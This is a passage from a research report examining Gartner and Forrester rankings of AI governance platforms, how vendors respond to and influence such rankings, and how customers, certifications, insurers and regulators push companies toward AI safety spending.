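In a passage of the companion report quoted by Holistic AI, Gartner also warns that over 100 vendors market AI governance capabilities, but "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of the people who run AI governance in large enterprises. Gartner attributes this to "the nascent state of the market".

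This is hard to reconcile with Gartner's rule of drawing Magic Quadrants only for markets that are "established, distinct and viable". Gartner could reply that demand is established even though the products are young. But a buyer who sees only the chart will see three Leaders and may not realize that their products might fall short of the buyer's needs. Holistic AI says it earned the best score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5.

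Vendors quickly used the chart in their publicity. The day after Gartner published it, Trustible (2026) issued a press release about its "Honorable Mention", a mention that did not place it among the 13 vendors on the chart. Holistic AI included Gartner's warning in its own announcement. The warning helps vendors on the chart because it encourages buyers to ignore most of the others.

Forrester's ranking of AI governance solutions, the Forrester Wave, had a cut-off of 14 May 2025 for product features, about a year before Gartner's chart. Spotlight AR lists Forrester's four conditions for inclusion. A vendor had to sell a product that supports a company's whole AI governance programme, compete regularly for enterprise customers, come up often in Forrester's conversations with clients, and be recognised as a competitor by other vendors.

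Three of Forrester's conditions therefore require a vendor to be well known already. A start-up with an excellent test for harmful behaviour but few customers would fail them, much as NewVendor struggled in Melchester because nobody at Gartner had heard of it. The conditions do protect buyers from relying on a company that might go out of business within a year, which is a real concern in a young market.

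The three firms' charts have similar designs:

| | Gartner | Forrester | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Magic Quadrant | Wave | MarketScape |
| Vertical axis | Ability to execute | Current offering | Capabilities |
| Horizontal axis | Completeness of vision | Strategy | Strategies |
| Preferred number of vendors | 15–25 | 10–12 | 10–15 |

Each chart combines what a vendor can do now with where it is heading.

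### A hype cycle for governance

Gartner published its first Hype Cycle for AI Governance on 21 July 2026, with 32 entries in six groups. According to Software Strategies Blog's *34% of enterprises govern AI with policies they only partly follow*, Gartner expects only five to reach mainstream adoption within two years: responsible AI, AI guardrails, data access governance, digital ethics and ontologies (formal descriptions of how concepts relate to each other). Some of these are products and others are closer to principles. A company can buy a guardrail that blocks certain outputs, but it is less clear what adopting digital ethics by 2028 would mean.

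Responsible AI has advanced roughly on schedule. In 2022, Gartner estimated that it was five to ten years from mainstream adoption. The estimate fell to two to five years in 2024 and to less than two in 2026. For AI TRiSM, Gartner estimated two to five years in both 2024 and 2026. Both estimates could be right if AI TRiSM becomes mainstream in 2028 or 2029, but the expected date could also keep moving back.

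The most surprising entry is mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain how a model produces its answers by studying its internal calculations. AI developers and academics do most of this work, and some hope to use it to check whether a model is deceiving people. Gartner put it in the group on AI security, along with AI TRiSM and disinformation security. Its inclusion may introduce the research to more executives, but most of them can't do much with it. A bank that uses a closed model over the internet, for example, can't inspect those calculations. It can ask the developer what interpretability tests it ran, and a few large customers asking might have some influence.

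The blog also reports a Gartner survey in which 34% of organisations had well-defined AI governance policies but followed them only partly. Another 22% had basic or ad hoc policies. The first figure is a fairly direct measure of decoupling, if respondents answered honestly. Many companies may therefore need someone with the authority to enforce their existing policies more than they need another policy. Software that blocks forbidden actions might help, though companies can switch it off.

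Gartner kept splitting AI risk into more categories as AI agents spread. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* lists agentic AI governance and agentic AI security as separate entries. A hospital that wants to supervise one scheduling agent could look under either entry, or under AI governance platforms, AI TRiSM or AI observability. Gartner's customer relationship management clients had a similar problem, and one analyst worried that a buyer might have to speak to eight colleagues to find out what to do.

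In October, Gartner announced that the 2026 hype cycle for AI "Puts Control Ahead of Capability". It said the main question for companies had shifted from whether they could build with AI to whether they could account for what their AI was doing and what it cost. Observability software would spot problems, and governance software would enforce company policies in response.

As part of this control, Gartner recommends budgets for individual AI sessions, with automatic cut-offs to stop an agent from running up a large bill. These cut-offs can also stop an agent that is stuck or has strayed far from its task. But an action's cost is a poor guide to its harm, since an agent can email a patient's records to the wrong person for less than a cent.

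### What the criteria reward and leave out

Gartner has published two lists of what it looks for in an AI governance platform. Peer Insights gives eight mandatory features, last updated in November 2025, and the abstract of the companion report names the 13 capabilities that Gartner scored in 2026. The abstract doesn't give their weights. The lists overlap heavily, and together they show which kinds of safety work the category includes:

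| Safety work | Place in Gartner's published criteria |
|---|---|
| Listing a company's AI systems | Mandatory feature and scored capability |
| Enforcing policies on AI systems | Mandatory feature and scored capability |
| Collecting evidence of compliance | Mandatory feature and scored capability |
| Overseeing AI agents | One of the four uses that Gartner scores |
| Testing for bias and security flaws | The platform stores the results |
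| Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | An example of what a connected tool might do |
| Independent audit | "Audit" means a log of activity, though approval steps can include assessments with third parties |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons | Not mentioned |
| Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend | Not mentioned |

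Three of the 13 scored capabilities (tracking the value of AI, ease of implementation and a business-friendly design) are about returns and convenience. These matter, because a platform that employees find tedious won't contain accurate records. Still, a vendor can improve its scores on them without making any AI system safer.

Some of the omissions are reasonable. A bank doesn't train large models, so it has no use for software that does alignment research. Developers are better placed to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. A platform for records and approvals also doesn't have to do the testing itself. Gartner covers some of what is missing in other research, and in its 2024 advice on AI TRiSM it told companies to test their systems constantly.

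The treatment of testing is a more serious weakness, because a platform can store a bad test as easily as a good one. For example, a hospital might require a test report before it approves any diagnostic software. If a supplier uploads a study of 50 patients from one clinic and a manager signs it off, the platform records the time and the manager's name. The hospital then has an inventory entry, an approval and an audit trail, but it doesn't know whether the software works on its own patients. To find out, it would need a statistician to test the software on a few hundred past cases.

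The word "audit" causes a similar problem. To an accountant, it usually means that someone independent has checked the books, but in Gartner's list it means that the software keeps a record of what happened. Such a record would help an outside auditor but can't replace one, because the company being checked chooses what to log and what to test. Kornutick said in February that "Point-in-time audits are simply not enough" for AI systems that keep changing. She is right that an audit from January may reveal little about a system that the company altered in March. Continuous monitoring can address that problem, but it isn't an independent check when the company does it itself.

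### A new budget line or a narrower idea of safety?

A recognised product category can make spending on AI safety easier to approve. A compliance officer can show the board a shortlist of suppliers and a forecast that other companies are buying too, instead of asking for money to "make our AI safer" with no price or supplier to name. The purchase may also lead to more safety work. Holistic AI, which sells software that finds a company's AI systems, says most enterprises don't know what AI they are running. The claim is plausible despite the firm's commercial interest, and a company can't test a system it doesn't know it has. A bank that expected to find 20 AI systems and found 60 would have good reason to increase its testing budget.

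Gartner's financial argument for the platforms is that effective governance technology could reduce regulatory expenses by 20%. If a company spends $1 million a year on complying with AI rules, a platform that costs $150,000 would save it $200,000 and pay for itself even if it prevented no accidents. That makes the purchase easy to approve, but it gives the company no reason to spend more than regulators require.

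The case against the category is that it leads buyers to think of safety as something software vendors sell. To chart a market, analysts need enough vendors, products similar enough to compare, and clients who ask about them. Inventories and approval systems meet all three conditions. Independent audits and alignment research don't fit as easily, because an audit is a service that depends on who does it and alignment research has no product for a bank to buy. A board that has paid for a platform from a vendor rated a Leader may think it has dealt with AI risk and turn down a later request for outside testing.

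Both effects could occur in the same market. A company with no AI governance probably gains from the category, since a list of systems and a few enforced rules are better than nothing. The narrowing is a bigger danger at companies that already test carefully, because they might replace some of that work with software. Gartner's survey of 360 organisations doesn't show which effect is larger, because it compares how effective organisations are at governance, not how much they test. A better study would follow companies for a year or two before and after they bought a platform and record what they spent on testing and outside audits.

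The category may also disappear, and the budget line could go with it. Gartner expects the market to consolidate as buyers' requirements become clearer, and warns that consolidation could stifle innovation and leave customers with products that no longer suit them. It also tells companies to consider whether they could monitor AI risks with business intelligence software instead of new technology. If larger companies bought most of the 13 vendors and only five were left, the analysts' rule of thumb would favour dropping the chart. The compliance officer would then have to defend the same spending under another name, or as one feature in a much larger software contract.

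## Do analyst rankings change what vendors build and buyers choose?

Rankings change how vendors behave, and sometimes what their engineers work on. Their effect on buyers' choices is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from people who publish rankings or advise vendors on them. Few buyers have had time to act on Gartner's June 2026 chart of AI governance platforms, but the 13 vendors on it already have a reason to care about their positions.

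### How Gartner makes a Magic Quadrant

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* (2009), Pollock and Williams tried to find out how Gartner places vendors on its chart. A vendor seeking a place fills in a questionnaire. The marketing director of SoleSys, their name for a vendor regularly ranked as a Leader, said the answers ran to about 50 pages and covered topics from product strategy to individual features. Gartner's analysts also talk to customers the vendor suggests, other analysts and what Gartner calls "unnamed clients". They then score the vendor from 1 to 3 on each sub-criterion.

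The unnamed clients matter a lot because one analyst may have to follow dozens of vendors around the world. The analyst in the study talked to a large network of customers by phone and at conferences, and chose whom to listen to. An American IT director who had until recently led a user group for SoftCo, one of the vendors, complained that the analyst had never called him. Gartner keeps the names secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an analyst has heard from typical customers or just from talkative ones.

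Gartner itself presents the chart as an opinion rather than a measurement. In a 2026 talk reported in Influencer Relations' *Beyond the Dot*, Gartner analyst Pia Orup Lund called it "the Gartner opinion based on data". Vendors see a draft and may correct its facts, but they have to use a separate appeals process if they disagree with the analysis.

The number of Magic Quadrant charts is growing. *Invest Implications* (Mahon, Nigam and Dixit, 2024) counted 71 Magic Quadrants covering 663 vendors in the 12 months to May 2024. *Magic Quadrant Vendor Participation Report, 1Q26* (Woodyer, 2026) counted 124 charts and 1,039 vendors by June 2026.

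Gartner asks vendors for less evidence for some of its newer charts. Rockhold's *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence* reports that Gartner is trying out a lighter format for emerging markets, including AI application security and disinformation security. Vendors get fewer than ten questions and three weeks to answer, and the analyst's own opinion counts for more. Gartner may redraw these charts as often as every eight weeks, which suits a fast-changing market but leaves little time to test whether a security product stops attacks.

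### A software project with an analyst watching

Pollock and Williams also had a year's access to the email of Sergio, the IT manager who defended SoftCo when a Gartner analyst criticised it. SoftCo was building a customer management system for Sergio's organisation, and the project was floundering. Gartner had given SoftCo a poor score for ability to execute, and the analyst was watching three SoftCo customers, including Sergio's organisation, to see whether SoftCo could deliver.

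Sergio made sure SoftCo knew this, telling its executives that Gartner was following "every twist with great interest". SoftCo sent highly competent people to get the system live by 10 October, and Sergio told a colleague that it was behaving like a partner at last. The ranking had given one customer some power over a large supplier, and SoftCo put more skilled work into the product as a result.

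It also made Sergio reluctant to delay the launch. When serious problems appeared shortly beforehand, some of his team asked him to postpone it. He feared that a delay would confirm Gartner's low opinion of SoftCo, and that SoftCo might then stop investing in his sector. He wrote to the team that they would be going live "without adequate testing/training". They missed the launch date, set another and launched with many problems unsolved. A few days later they had to shut the system down.

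Sergio told the analyst that the project was "continuing to go really well" and didn't mention the chaos. On the next chart, SoftCo's dot was slightly higher, but the company's rank was the same.

This is a single case from the 2000s, and nobody knows how SoftCo would have treated the project without Gartner. But the emails show people at the vendor and the customer citing the ranking as they made decisions, which is better evidence than a later interview. The case is also a warning for safety work, because when the analyst was checking whether SoftCo could deliver quickly, the customer responded by cutting the tests.

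### How vendors respond to rankings

Earlier research on rankings describes two main responses. One is conformance, where an organisation changes what it does to fit the criteria, as SoftCo did when it sent better engineers. The other is gaming, where it improves its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Sergio's cheerful email to the analyst was a kind of gaming, though it came from a customer.

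In the eighth chapter of *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams argue that software vendors go further and try to change the ranking itself. Their analyst relations staff spend years getting to know individual analysts. They ask what an analyst assumes, how the scoring works and what the analyst thinks of their company. One adviser said the best time to influence the criteria is the "off-season", after one chart has come out and before work on the next begins.

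The chapter names four tactics that vendors use against their rivals.

**Leapfrogging a rival** means overtaking a competitor on an analyst's chart, if necessary by getting the competitor moved down. One analyst said that vendors used briefings about their own products to call rivals "complete rubbish" and to boast of customers who had dropped a rival's software. Vendors can also argue for different criteria. One company whose product hadn't changed fell from the top section of a chart after a competitor persuaded the analyst to change what the chart measured.

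**De-positioning a competitor** can mean getting rid of the chart on which it does well. An analyst relations manager worked for a vendor that led the ranking for one type of product but was at the bottom of the ranking for another. He collected evidence that customers now wanted both types together, and persuaded the analyst firm to replace the two charts with one for combined products. The old rankings last appeared in 2015, and his employer led the new one for three years.

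**Owning the market** means helping create a category that suits your product. One manager helped shape an analyst firm's "Web Services" category by showing that the market had enough revenue and enough competing vendors to deserve a ranking. According to an internal document from the study, such a campaign can take one or two years.

**Encouraging a breakout** means getting a broad ranking split into narrower ones. Pollock and Williams saw one ranking of security software become eight overnight. A product that had looked good overall might now be rated excellent at two or three of the eight jobs and weak at the rest, and its rivals could show that evidence to customers. Rankings can also split by region, and a big global vendor with no presence in North America may then be missing from the chart for that region.

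These tactics can affect products as well as publicity. Some vendors use rankings to judge their own business units, so a unit may lose standing and investment when its ranking is discontinued. Pollock and Williams heard that it was not uncommon for a vendor to retire a product after this happened.

Much of this evidence comes from webinars, documents and interviews with analyst relations staff, whose jobs depend on the belief that rankings can be influenced. They are likely to remember their successes, and the chapter doesn't say how often the tactics fail. But analysts gave similar accounts. One said, "We are aware that we are being manipulated to some degree." Analysts gain nothing by admitting this, so it is probably true.

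### Funding, reputation and pay

There doesn't seem to be a published study of vendors' sales or share prices after a Magic Quadrant comes out. The closest quantitative test is of another Gartner product, the Cool Vendor award for young companies.

*From Signalling to Endorsement* (Klus, 2020) compared 88 financial technology firms that had won the award with 88 that hadn't, chosen from 3,530 candidates to match the winners by age, number of employees and country. The winners had raised about twice as much money (a difference of 0.707 in the natural logarithm of total funding, with a standard error of 0.333). The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 6% more money to almost four times as much.

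The bigger problem is that total funding includes money raised before the award, and only 41 of the 88 winners raised any money afterwards. When Klus left those 41 out, the remaining winners no longer had significantly more funding than their matches (t = 1.62). He took this as a sign that the award attracted money rather than the other way round. But with about half the sample gone, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The exclusion also removes many of the most promising companies. A firm with an excellent product might impress both Gartner and investors, and matching by age, size and country wouldn't correct for that.

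Klus also interviewed people at 21 winning firms. Some had actively sought the award from Gartner, but one nearly missed the email announcing it and then wondered, "what is a Cool Vendor?" Any effect on funding would therefore vary a lot between firms. A better test would match companies by how much funding they had raised before the award and compare how much they raised in the two years after it.

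He cites research linking securities analysts' coverage of a company to the company issuing new shares and to easier trading in its shares. Those studies don't measure how a change in Gartner's ranking of a software vendor affects that vendor.

The evidence is better on companies that buy technology. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, studied 109 large American companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight technologies that had been in fashion, such as e-commerce and data warehouses. He measured how often each company's name appeared in articles that also mentioned a technology on the rise, and how much the company had budgeted for such technologies.

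| Outcome | When the press linked a company to a fashionable technology more often | When the company invested in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation score, next year | Up 0.52% for each 1% more mentions | Up 0.66 points (on a 1–10 scale) for each $1 million |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus, next year | Up about 0.27% for each 1% more mentions | Up about $45,000 for each $1 million |
| Company performance | No better or worse | Worse the next year, better by the third |

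A company with a reputation score of 6.0 and 10% more mentions would have scored about 6.3 the next year. The effect held even for companies that hadn't invested in the technology. The investment figure of 0.66 points per $1 million can't apply to large sums, because spending $14 million would then take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

Wang measured reputation and pay a year after the press coverage, so they are less likely to have caused it. But ambitious, well-run companies may attract journalists and also go on to do well. Because the study is about press coverage, it doesn't show that analysts created the fashions.

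If the same pattern holds for AI governance, an executive could benefit from being associated with the subject without paying for any of the work. Performance improved only at companies that invested, and the improvement took up to three years to appear.

Researchers could test the Magic Quadrant's effect more directly by comparing vendors just above and just below the line that separates Leaders from Challengers or Visionaries. These vendors should be nearly alike, so a jump in sales among those just above the line would suggest that the label mattered. The test would fail if analysts first decided which vendors deserved to be Leaders and then adjusted their positions to match. Share prices would be a less useful measure for AI governance vendors, because IBM sells so many other things that one chart would hardly move its shares, and many of its smaller competitors are not publicly traded.

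### Buyers who distrust the chart and use it

Many people in the industry say that some buyers consider only vendors ranked as Leaders. Influencer Relations' *Magic Quadrant* claims that the chart can affect billions of dollars of purchases, but it gives no data on how many shortlists follow the chart. Outsiders would find this hard to measure because companies seldom publish the names of vendors they never contacted.

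Buyers are often sceptical of the rankings. Customers in the 2009 study joked that the Magic Quadrant might be flawed. The IT director whom the analyst never called thought the analyst was arrogant, but added that "he does know a lot and Gartner is important". Sergio told SoftCo that every IT director in his sector would know Gartner's comments, but whether they would agree with them was "something else!"

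Pollock and Williams concluded that people doubted the research but used it anyway. Sergio's emails suggest one reason. He could doubt SoftCo's rating and still use it to get better engineers, because SoftCo cared about the rating. An analyst's opinion can also help in an argument with colleagues, as it probably did for the sceptics on Melchester's council.

Gartner discourages buyers from considering only the vendors on the chart. Lund told her audience that vendors missing from it "could be very relevant" to a particular buyer. The advice is sensible, and it also gives clients a reason to call Gartner's analysts, a service the company sells.

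### Ranked vendors as paying clients

Gartner ranks some of its own clients, so critics suspect that vendors can pay for a better ranking. People who have worked at Gartner reject this. Rich, who had left Gartner six years earlier, wrote in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* (2013) that vendors can't buy ratings and that analysts' pay doesn't depend on what vendors spend. CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (2012), a post on a Gartner analyst's blog, warned that a salesperson who lobbies for a vendor may annoy the analyst and bring the vendor closer scrutiny.

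The subtler worry is that paying clients learn more about what analysts want. Gartner (2009) said that vendors pay mainly for access to its analysts, to try out ideas and hear what the analysts see in the market. Rich defended the ratings but conceded that money can influence the process.

A finding that clients rank higher wouldn't by itself prove favouritism, because large vendors may be more likely both to be clients and to rank well. For example, a chart might have ten large vendors and ten small ones, where half of the large vendors are Leaders and none of the small ones are, whether or not they pay. If eight of the large vendors and two of the small ones were clients, four of the ten clients would be Leaders, compared with one of the ten non-clients. Clients would be four times as likely to be Leaders even though payment made no difference. It would be more informative to check whether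 vendors' positions changed after they started or stopped paying, compared with those of similar vendors.

Two vendors took their complaints to court. ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued Gartner for ranking it as a Niche Player and claimed $132 million in damages, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). ZL argued that buyers would read the label as a warning that its products were "not good choices", Research Live (2010) reported. Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the case in 2009, let ZL try again and dismissed the new version in 2010. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011).

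Gartner won because Fogel held that its ranking was an opinion, which American law protects, rather than a statement of fact. ZL had also challenged Gartner's description of its research as "independent and objective". Tushnet (2009) reports in *software ranking mere opinion not fact* that the court called this "mere puffery", meaning promotional talk that nobody could prove false.

NetScout, which makes network monitoring tools, sued Gartner in 2014 after Gartner ranked it as a Challenger rather than a Leader. Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model* quotes NetScout's claim that Gartner rewards clients "who spend substantial sums" by ranking them higher. APMdigest's *Connecticut Court Issues Decision in Favor of NetScout* reports that a Connecticut court refused to dismiss the case in December 2015. But Gartner won in the trial court in September 2017, and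 Gartner (2017) repeated that it "is not 'pay for play.'"

The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld that result in 2020. According to the summary in Justia's *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc*, the court held that Gartner's statements about NetScout were opinions, for which NetScout couldn't sue. Gartner (2020) went too far when it announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". A court can class a ranking as an opinion without deciding whether it is fair or whether clients get better rankings. The case neither proved nor disproved NetScout's accusation.

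### AI governance vendors announce their positions

Although courts treat a Magic Quadrant as opinion, vendors present it as proof in their press releases. After Gartner ranked AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026, Truyo (2026), one of the three Leaders, said it believed the recognition "validates both our vision and our execution". Holistic AI, the only Challenger, called its placement "an independent validation", and said in another announcement that the evaluations could show buyers that its platform "works in production". Truyo's release ends with Gartner's standard disclaimer that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact, and that Gartner doesn't endorse any vendor.

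Some announcements are vague about the result. LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that tests AI systems, announced its "recognition" in the Magic Quadrant without saying where it placed. It said the chart "confirms our approach: check-list based governance is not enough". The company may be right about checklists, but Gartner's main scoring criteria in this market include listing AI systems and collecting evidence of compliance.

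Trustible announced the same honorable mention twice. On 17 June it said Gartner had "recognized" it and that the mention "validates what our customers already know". It also cited a Gartner forecast that the market would grow by 67.5% a year from $65 million in 2024. That implies about $182 million in 2026, less than both Gartner forecasts for that year, $275 million and $492 million. Five weeks later, Trustible (2026) issued a milder version. It changed "recognized" to "mentioned" and "validates" to "reflects", used "in our view" twice and dropped the forecast. Trustible gave no reason for the changes.

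Vendors also use the report to find customers. IBM's web page *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers the full report to anyone who fills in a form. IBM learns who is interested in AI governance software, and the prospective buyer gets a report that names IBM as a Leader.

None of this shows that the ranking changed sales. Truyo and Trustible published their first announcements within a week of the chart, before most large companies could have finished a purchase. The announcements don't compare orders before and after the chart, and a vendor whose sales stayed flat would have had the same reason to publish one. To find an effect, researchers would need to know what share of its bids each vendor won before and after June, and whether buyers had seen the chart when they drew up their shortlists.

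The announcements don't show that the products became safer either. Gartner assessed software that already existed, so a good position can't have caused the qualities that earned it. If the ranking does improve products, it will do so later, as vendors prepare for the next one. A vendor might build software that finds unregistered AI agents, which would be conformance and probably useful. Or it might rename an old list of software licences an "agent registry". Vendors can also solicit customer reviews, and Rockhold urges them to collect more on Gartner Peer Insights. The first 20 AI governance products listed there had only 53 ratings between them, so a vendor could change its standing by persuading ten happy customers to write reviews.

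Trustible says in its releases that its customers approve four times as many uses of AI, get proposals through intake ten times faster and cut governance time by 60%. These could be real improvements for a company whose proposals sat in a queue for months. But all three figures measure speed, as Gartner's analyst did when he watched SoftCo, and a reviewer who approved every proposal without reading it would score well on them. A buyer interested in safety would want to know how many dangerous proposals the reviewers caught and how many they missed.

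## Do customers, insurers and regulators make companies pay for safety work?

Customers, insurers and regulators can make companies pay for safety work because a company that refuses can lose a sale, lose insurance cover or be fined. Ignoring an analyst usually has much milder consequences. These demands are therefore the main rival explanation for safety budgets. In December 2026 they existed but were uneven. Few companies seemed to hold an AI certificate, American insurers were more interested in excluding AI from cover than in testing it, and lawmakers had postponed or dropped some of the most expensive duties.

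### What customers ask for

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent that books appointments. Its purchasing department sends the vendor a questionnaire asking which model the agent uses, who has tested it, where patients' records go and whether the vendor will warn the hospital before changing the model. A vendor that won't answer loses the sale, so the vendor answers and attaches whatever evidence it has. The hospital's lawyers then copy the important answers into the contract, so that a false one is a breach.

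How much safety work this produces depends on the evidence the hospital accepts. A vendor can answer "yes" to "Do you test for errors?" in a few minutes. But if the hospital wants the agent's error rate on 500 of the hospital's own past bookings, someone has to run the test, and a bad result may lead to repairs.

The effect of customer pressure also depends on bargaining power. A start-up with four customers will do a lot to keep a hospital's business, so the hospital has much more say over the terms than it would when buying access to a model from OpenAI or Google. Customer pressure therefore probably reaches small vendors first and the developers of the largest models last, unless many customers ask for the same thing.

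Contracts also settle who pays after something goes wrong. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that a new Colorado law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision-making, and advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors. A bank, for example, couldn't make its vendor pay for the bank's own discrimination, so it has more reason to check its loan decisions beforehand.

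Analysts may prompt some customers' demands, since Gartner's advice on AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM) included asking vendors for verifiable evidence. If a hospital based its questions on that advice and a vendor paid for tests to answer them, both the customer and the analyst would have influenced the spending.

### Certificates and who holds them

A vendor with 300 customers doesn't want to answer 300 different questionnaires, so it looks for a certificate that most customers will accept. The best known for AI is the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which an auditor checks, among other things, whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. Because the certificate covers management, it doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular model's answers.

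Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* counted over 200 certified organisations around the end of 2025, and said that a growing number of enterprises were including the standard's requirements in their calls for bids. Armilla doesn't say how many enterprises were doing this, and it has a reason to emphasise the trend because it insures AI systems and uses evidence based on the standard. The number of certificates has probably risen since. Still, Britain alone had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, roughly twice the number of certified organisations Armilla counted a year later.

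AIUC-1 is a newer standard, written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, holds the certificate, but it isn't clear how many other companies do. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the test scenarios were modelled on documented failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. Such testing is closer to evaluation than a check of management records is. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" before certification.

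AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible, while outside auditors collect evidence and write reports. Critics compare this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified a bad agent. That prospect deters AIUC less if other insurers bear most of the risk.

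Some big AI developers and buyers are also working together on certification. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Siemens and Mastercard among the founding members of the Appia Foundation, which aims to develop shared methods for assessing AI systems. Mastercard has some relevant experience, because card companies once made much of the retail industry pay for security.

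### How security standards spread

In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies agreed on PCI DSS, a common standard for protecting card numbers. Card companies impose the standard on banks by contract, and the banks impose it on merchants that take cards. Many merchants were slow to comply. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline, and reward banks whose merchants met it. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that about three quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied.

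The fines probably weren't the only cause. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a huge theft of card data, which must have frightened other retailers. But unlike an analyst's forecast, Visa's programme had a named standard, a deadline and fines for missing it.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a supplier protects its customers' data, using criteria from the American accountants' institute. No general law requires a software company to have one, and no company like Visa drove its spread, but large customers ask for it, and a start-up without one may face a long questionnaire or lose the deal. A "Type II" report covers how well the protections worked over several months, so a supplier can't produce one at short notice.

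AI certificates are more likely to spread as SOC 2 did, because no single company stands between AI vendors and their customers the way Visa stands between shops and card payments. Their requirements are also harder to standardise. An auditor can check whether a shop encrypts card numbers, but an AI agent's safety depends on what each customer lets it do. Even a well-established certificate does not guarantee security. In 2013, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from Target weeks after it had passed its PCI DSS assessment.

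### Insurers and the cover they remove

An insurer can demand safety work much as a customer can. It asks applicants for evidence, and charges more or refuses cover if the evidence is poor. Most insurers don't yet do this for AI. Most AI cover is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, describes the risk from AI agents as "largely unpriced". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* says the report puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* adds that the exposure is concentrated in policies for cyber attacks, directors' liability, general liability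 and technology errors. AIUC would profit if insurers took the warning seriously. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

Insurers are starting to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it, according to the law firm Fenwick. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offers three exclusions for generative AI, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). One removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to product liability. More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody will know how many use them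 until policies come up for renewal.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

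An invented example shows how the type of policy changes a company's reasons to test. A company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Testing costs $30,000 a year and halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $50,000 a year.

| Insurance | Who bears the loss | What the company saves by testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
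| Silent cover at the same price for everyone | The insurer | Nothing | No |
| AI exclusion | The company | $50,000 a year on average | Yes |
| AI exclusion, and the company has only $1 million to lose | The company up to $1 million, then whoever was harmed | $10,000 a year on average | No |
| A premium that depends on test results | The insurer | Up to $50,000 off the premium | Yes, if the discount is above $30,000 |

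An exclusion can therefore encourage testing even if the insurer doesn't ask for it, but only at a company that has enough to lose and has noticed the exclusion. Many haven't noticed, according to Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company, DLTASKOP, would benefit if people believed her, because it aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. A premium tied to testing would also give the start-up with little to lose a reason to test, if it had to buy insurance, which a large customer could require.

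A few insurers already make cover depend on testing. ElevenLabs told Coverager that its AIUC-1 test results had enabled "leading insurers" to offer a policy covering what its customers' AI agents do. Its announcement gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something untrue. Reuters (2025) reported that Armilla uses its own tests to estimate how likely a system is to fail and what the failure would cost, while insurers normally rely on years of claims. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars for defined failures of an AI product, with Munich Re supplying the technical expertise.

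Insurers need new kinds of evidence to write these policies. Kenneally says that standard cyber security controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, so cyber insurers' existing questionnaires would miss most of the problem.

There seems to be no reliable published figure for how much less a tested system costs to insure. According to agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, an anonymous marketing site and so a weak source, no standard rates exist and insurers are working from very few policies. That is plausible for a market this new. Without a known discount, a safety manager can't tell the finance director how much of the testing budget would be recovered through lower premiums.

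### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act makes its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

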